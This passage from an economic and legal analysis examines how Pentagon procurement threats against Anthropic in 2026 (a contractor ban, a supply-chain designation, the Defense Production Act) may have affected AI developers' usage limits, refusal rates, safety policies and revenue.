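|---|---|---|---|
| One year of the Pentagon agreement at its ceiling | $100 million | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| All Pentagon work | $500 million | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| All effects of the government's measures | $3 billion | 33% | 9% |

The shares based on 2025 sales are the better guide to the choice Amodei faced in February, because he could not be sure how fast the company would grow. On those figures, losing the contract would barely have reduced the company's sales, but the wider ban might have cost it a third of them.

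### How a threat changes the decision

Suppose a vendor with $9 billion in annual sales expects that giving in would cost it $180 million, or 2 percent of those sales, because some employees would quit and some customers would leave. If refusing would cost only a $100 million contract, the vendor should refuse. Now suppose the buyer adds a 10 percent chance of a ban that would cost the vendor $3 billion. The expected cost of refusing rises from $100 million to $400 million, and a vendor that cares only about money should give in. A 3 percent chance of the ban would be enough, since it would raise the expected cost of refusing to $190 million.

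How much a vendor loses by refusing also depends on how quickly the buyer can replace its product. If replacement takes six months, the vendor still keeps about half of that year's $100 million. Anthropic was in roughly this position in February, when Claude was the only leading model on classified systems. But by mid-June the Pentagon reported that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and promised that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026).

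Hegseth had other vendors, but none could take over the classified work that week. The difficulty of replacing Claude gave Anthropic some bargaining power. It may also help explain why Hegseth threatened penalties beyond taking his business elsewhere, since a buyer that can easily leave has little need for threats.

The threat of a penalty gives a buyer leverage only if the vendor can avoid the penalty by giving in. The government's lawyers weakened that leverage when they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models even after signing. A vendor that took this argument seriously would have less reason to accept the clause, since it could give up its limits and still be banned.

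### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a contractor ban, which would have taken away its other customers, and with the Defense Production Act, which would have left it unable to refuse.

Title I of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of its other work. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government has usually used these powers to get priority for military orders of goods a company already sells.

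Claude was already on the Pentagon's networks, so the government did not need its orders filled ahead of other customers'. It wanted the same product without two of Anthropic's restrictions. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Defense Production Act let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, since it had never supplied a model to anyone without one. The government could have answered that Anthropic regularly adjusted that policy for public-sector customers, so the two restrictions were negotiable.

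The limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, so an order to drop them would have required no engineering. An order to train a new model that refused less would have been much harder to enforce, because officials would have had to make unwilling researchers do skilled work and then judge whether the researchers had done it properly.

Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has ruled on these questions. The threat could still influence a vendor. If the government can take a product on its own terms, a vendor that refuses to sell may gain only a public record that it did not agree.

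### The ban on contractors' dealings

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic covered the company's suppliers as well as its customers. Google and Amazon both do business with the Pentagon, and Anthropic was expanding its arrangements with Google to secure computing power. A company that trains and runs large models could survive losing many customers more easily than losing its data centers.

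Anthropic told contractors the same day that a designation under Section 3252 could apply only to their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, and the government later conceded this. But Rao had based his estimate of "multiple billions" on how likely each customer was to take "a maximal reading" of the measures. A threat can therefore cost a vendor money even if it is unlawful, because a cautious customer may leave before a court rules. Although Judge Lin suspended the ban quickly for a lawsuit, the 27 days it took is a long time for a company deciding whether to renew a contract.

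The ban also burdened businesses that had no dispute with the Pentagon. Four technology trade associations described this burden to the appeals court in April in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They wrote that under the FASCSA designation, a contractor had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Claude's involvement could include code it had helped write years earlier, which a contractor often could not identify, let alone remove.

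The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to comply, but the associations say it pressed contractors to start within days or weeks. Some members expected to spend at least six months rebuilding and testing products that used Claude, and many had found no workable substitute for some tasks. The associations represent companies with an interest in looser procurement rules, and they did not name the members or total the costs. But their account is plausible because the Pentagon itself needed months to replace Claude.

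Contractors now have a reason to prefer vendors that are unlikely to quarrel with the Pentagon. If another ban would force a contractor to spend $4 million rebuilding a product, and the contractor sees a 5 percent chance of that happening, choosing a vendor with strict limits adds $200,000 to its expected costs. The contractor might prefer a slightly worse model from a vendor that has accepted "any lawful use". The Pentagon could then influence a developer's terms through the companies that buy the developer's models, without negotiating with the developer.

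### Contract terms

The clearest evidence that a buyer's pressure changed a developer's position involves Anthropic, a vendor known for refusing such demands. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told the company in the fall of 2025 to remove all its restrictions on use, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. The two sides never signed a final agreement, so the concession may not have taken effect.

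The evidence about the other vendors is less clear because they may have wanted the work on those terms anyway. OpenAI announced its move onto GenAI.mil about two weeks before Hegseth threatened Anthropic's executives with a designation, so fear of similar treatment can't easily explain that move, although it might have affected the classified deal on February 27.

Google signed its classified amendment in late April, after Lin had suspended the contractor ban. The FASCSA designation was still in force, so Google had some reason to worry, but less than in early March. xAI had no publicly known military restrictions to give up. Ordinary commercial interest seems to explain both companies' decisions better than fear of punishment does.

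Customers and employees also put pressure on vendors, sometimes in the opposite direction from the Pentagon. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days of a user boycott, which suggests that the public can sometimes reverse part of what a buyer has gained. About 600 Google employees opposed their company's deal but did not stop it.

### Published policies

Pentagon pressure explains little of the change in developers' general policies. Four developers had already loosened theirs before Hegseth issued his January 2026 memorandum, and no public document shows that he or his predecessors demanded the changes. But a large customer's buying power can influence a company without any demand. A developer may rewrite its rules to qualify for $200 million awards.

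Anthropic's planned expansion in October 2025 is harder to classify because it coincided with the Pentagon's demand but had reportedly been under discussion for months. Pressure might have affected its timing or details without being the original reason for it.

### Refusals and monitoring

Government buyers have influenced how often models refuse requests. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less, and the Pentagon proposed "minimal refusal rates" to OpenAI, which denies agreeing to them.

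A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean less caution. For example, evaluators might give a model 500 legitimate requests, such as summarizing a captured weapons manual, and 500 requests for help with war crimes. If the model used to refuse 150 of the legitimate requests and now refuses 25, but still refuses 490 of the criminal ones, it has become more useful without becoming much more dangerous. If it now refuses only 300 of the criminal ones, its developer has weakened a safeguard. Either change would lower the overall refusal rate, and nobody has published figures that would show which one describes the models now in military use.

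Anthropic has much less information about how the military uses Claude than about how commercial customers use it, probably mainly because of secrecy rather than pressure from the buyer. An intelligence agency can't let a vendor read prompts about its sources, even if the two are on good terms, and the Pentagon was already using Claude Gov in March 2025, months before the talks over GenAI.mil. Google's promise to adjust its filters on request is better evidence that a buyer obtained weaker safeguards, though some of those adjustments may be harmless. OpenAI says it kept full control of its filters, so a vendor apparently didn't have to give up that control to win classified work.

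### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The most serious possibility is that Pentagon pressure made developers less careful with the models they sell to everyone. The obvious case to examine is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how the company manages dangers such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or that might act harmfully on its own. Anthropic published a major revision of the policy on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline.

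Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to hold back a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The revised policy weakened that promise and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic said that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Apart from the date, nothing public ties the revision to the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three months of emails, the February 24 meeting and Michael's memorandum in detail, but did not mention the policy. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on customers' uses, and the policy does not set those limits. Weakening it would not have satisfied Hegseth, and two days after the meeting Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's actual demand. Rewriting a company's main safety policy also normally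 takes longer than an afternoon, so the work had very probably begun well before the meeting.

The link could also be less direct, because the 30-day target in Hegseth's January memorandum makes a developer that might pause for safety a less attractive supplier. But commercial customers also want the newest models quickly, and by 2026 they provided nearly all of Anthropic's revenue. Competition for their business explains the revision better than a contract worth about 1 percent of sales does.

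That competition continued after Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, partly to sound like a normal business. He also thought it was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research.

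PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that the filing came only weeks after Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced models. So the company's public position on safety did not simply weaken after February. Still, Mowshowitz's reading suggests that investors and rivals can discourage caution even without pressure from a defense department.

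### Worried customers and other vendors

After the ban, a hundred or more business customers contacted Anthropic and expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company. Investors raised similar concerns. The dispute had reached companies with no part in it, but only a minority of customers made contact. By April, more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, about twice as many as a few months earlier. Even if every worried customer belonged to that group, they would make up only about a tenth of it.

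The trade associations predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. That might not make developers less cautious, because a company that fears a designation could either drop its restrictions or stop seeking military work and keep them for its other customers. If companies stopped seeking military work, the Pentagon would have fewer suppliers and would probably lose the more careful ones. The associations did not report that any member had already done either.

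In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned the California court that the measures would chill "professional debate" about the risks of advanced AI. These employees signed a public document opposing the government, so the measures had not silenced them. But the brief can't show how many people were too worried to sign.

The appeals court's ruling in September probably made the threat more credible. A vendor negotiating with the Pentagon today has to take a designation more seriously than Anthropic did in February, when nobody had used the law this way. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The group was bipartisan, though its best-known members served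 Democratic presidents. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers.

### Anthropic's sales after it refused

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions, despite knowing about both threats, is the clearest evidence that buying power has limits. Its sales then grew faster than would have seemed plausible in the first week of March, when Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that businesses would "put pencils down on projects" with Anthropic.

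Anthropic's annual rate of sales rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. The programmer Willison (2026) defended these figures against skeptics by pointing out that Anthropic had published them while raising money, so inventing them would have been securities fraud. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third.

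This growth shows that a vendor can refuse the Pentagon and prosper, but the ban may still have cost Anthropic money. The company earned $28.5 billion from April through September. If it would have earned $29.5 billion without the dispute, its growth would have looked much the same to outsiders. The injunction also protected the company during those months, though not from the FASCSA designation.

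Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Customers' fears might have contributed, but other causes seem more important. Mowshowitz thought rival models had improved relative to Anthropic's, and Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

The company still considers the dispute a danger to its business. It warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the ban (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026), and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't prove that the losses have occurred.

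Few vendors could refuse as Anthropic did. A company with $50 million in sales, 60 percent of them to defense contractors, could lose $30 million under a similar ban. It might not survive long enough for a court to help, and it probably could not afford to sue in two courts at once. Anthropic had fast-growing civilian sales, a product the military could not quickly replace, and enough money for a long legal fight.

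Investors would also have trouble forcing Anthropic to give in to the Pentagon. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters after the share sale, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors.

### Politics as a separate cause

The government may have punished Anthropic partly because it disliked the company's politics. Trump called the company "radical left" when he announced the ban. In his leaked February memo to staff, Amodei attributed the Pentagon's hostility to Anthropic keeping its red lines in the contract dispute, and to two reasons unrelated to the contract: Anthropic had not supported Trump, and it favored AI regulation.

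Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also listed the June export controls among the government actions that had hurt it, although the Commerce Department imposed them over safeguards on new models and later lifted them.

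If politics was the main cause of the dispute, other vendors might conclude that they can keep their safety limits as long as they avoid criticizing the president. A vendor that supported the administration might even get limits that Anthropic could not. OpenAI's contract offers some support for this, because the Pentagon accepted a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance in March, days after punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI had also accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied most of its limits to existing law, so the Pentagon may have agreed to its terms because OpenAI had made a real concession, not as a political favor.

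### Evidence that would separate the causes

Dated contract drafts would help most in determining whether the Pentagon's buying power made developers less cautious. If OpenAI first proposed strict limits and weakened them after February 24, pressure from the Pentagon would be the likely reason. If its first draft already tied the limits to existing law, the company probably wanted those terms. The final version of OpenAI's disputed P00003 amendment and the classified agreements with Google and xAI would also show whether the Pentagon asked for weaker safeguards or the vendors offered them.

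Researchers could also compare the terms one vendor offers different buyers. The Dutch or Canadian military has far less power over an American developer than the Pentagon does. If Google gave those customers stricter terms and kept control of its filters, the Pentagon's leverage would be a good explanation. If Google gave everyone the same terms, a general change in its attitude toward military work would be more likely.

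Tests could help show whether requests from the military affected safeguards for the public. Evaluators would need to give the same harmless and harmful prompts to the government and public versions released before and after February 2026. A change only in the government version would suggest that the developer had adapted it to one customer. A rise in harmful answers from both versions would be more worrying, but it would not identify the cause, because developers also relax refusals to please ordinary users.

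The dates of internal drafts might be enough to settle whether the dispute with the Pentagon led Anthropic to weaken a promise in its scaling policy. If the company wrote the weaker promise before the Pentagon made its demands in the fall of 2025, the dispute could not have caused the change. If it wrote the promise later, the question would remain open unless the people who drafted it had discussed the Pentagon.

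The court rulings allow another comparison, because the threat of a designation became less credible after Lin's March injunction and more credible after the September decision. If vendors make concessions because they fear designation, those that negotiated after the September decision should have accepted weaker limits than similar vendors did over the summer. Too few contracts are known to test this yet, and the Pentagon keeps most of their terms secret.
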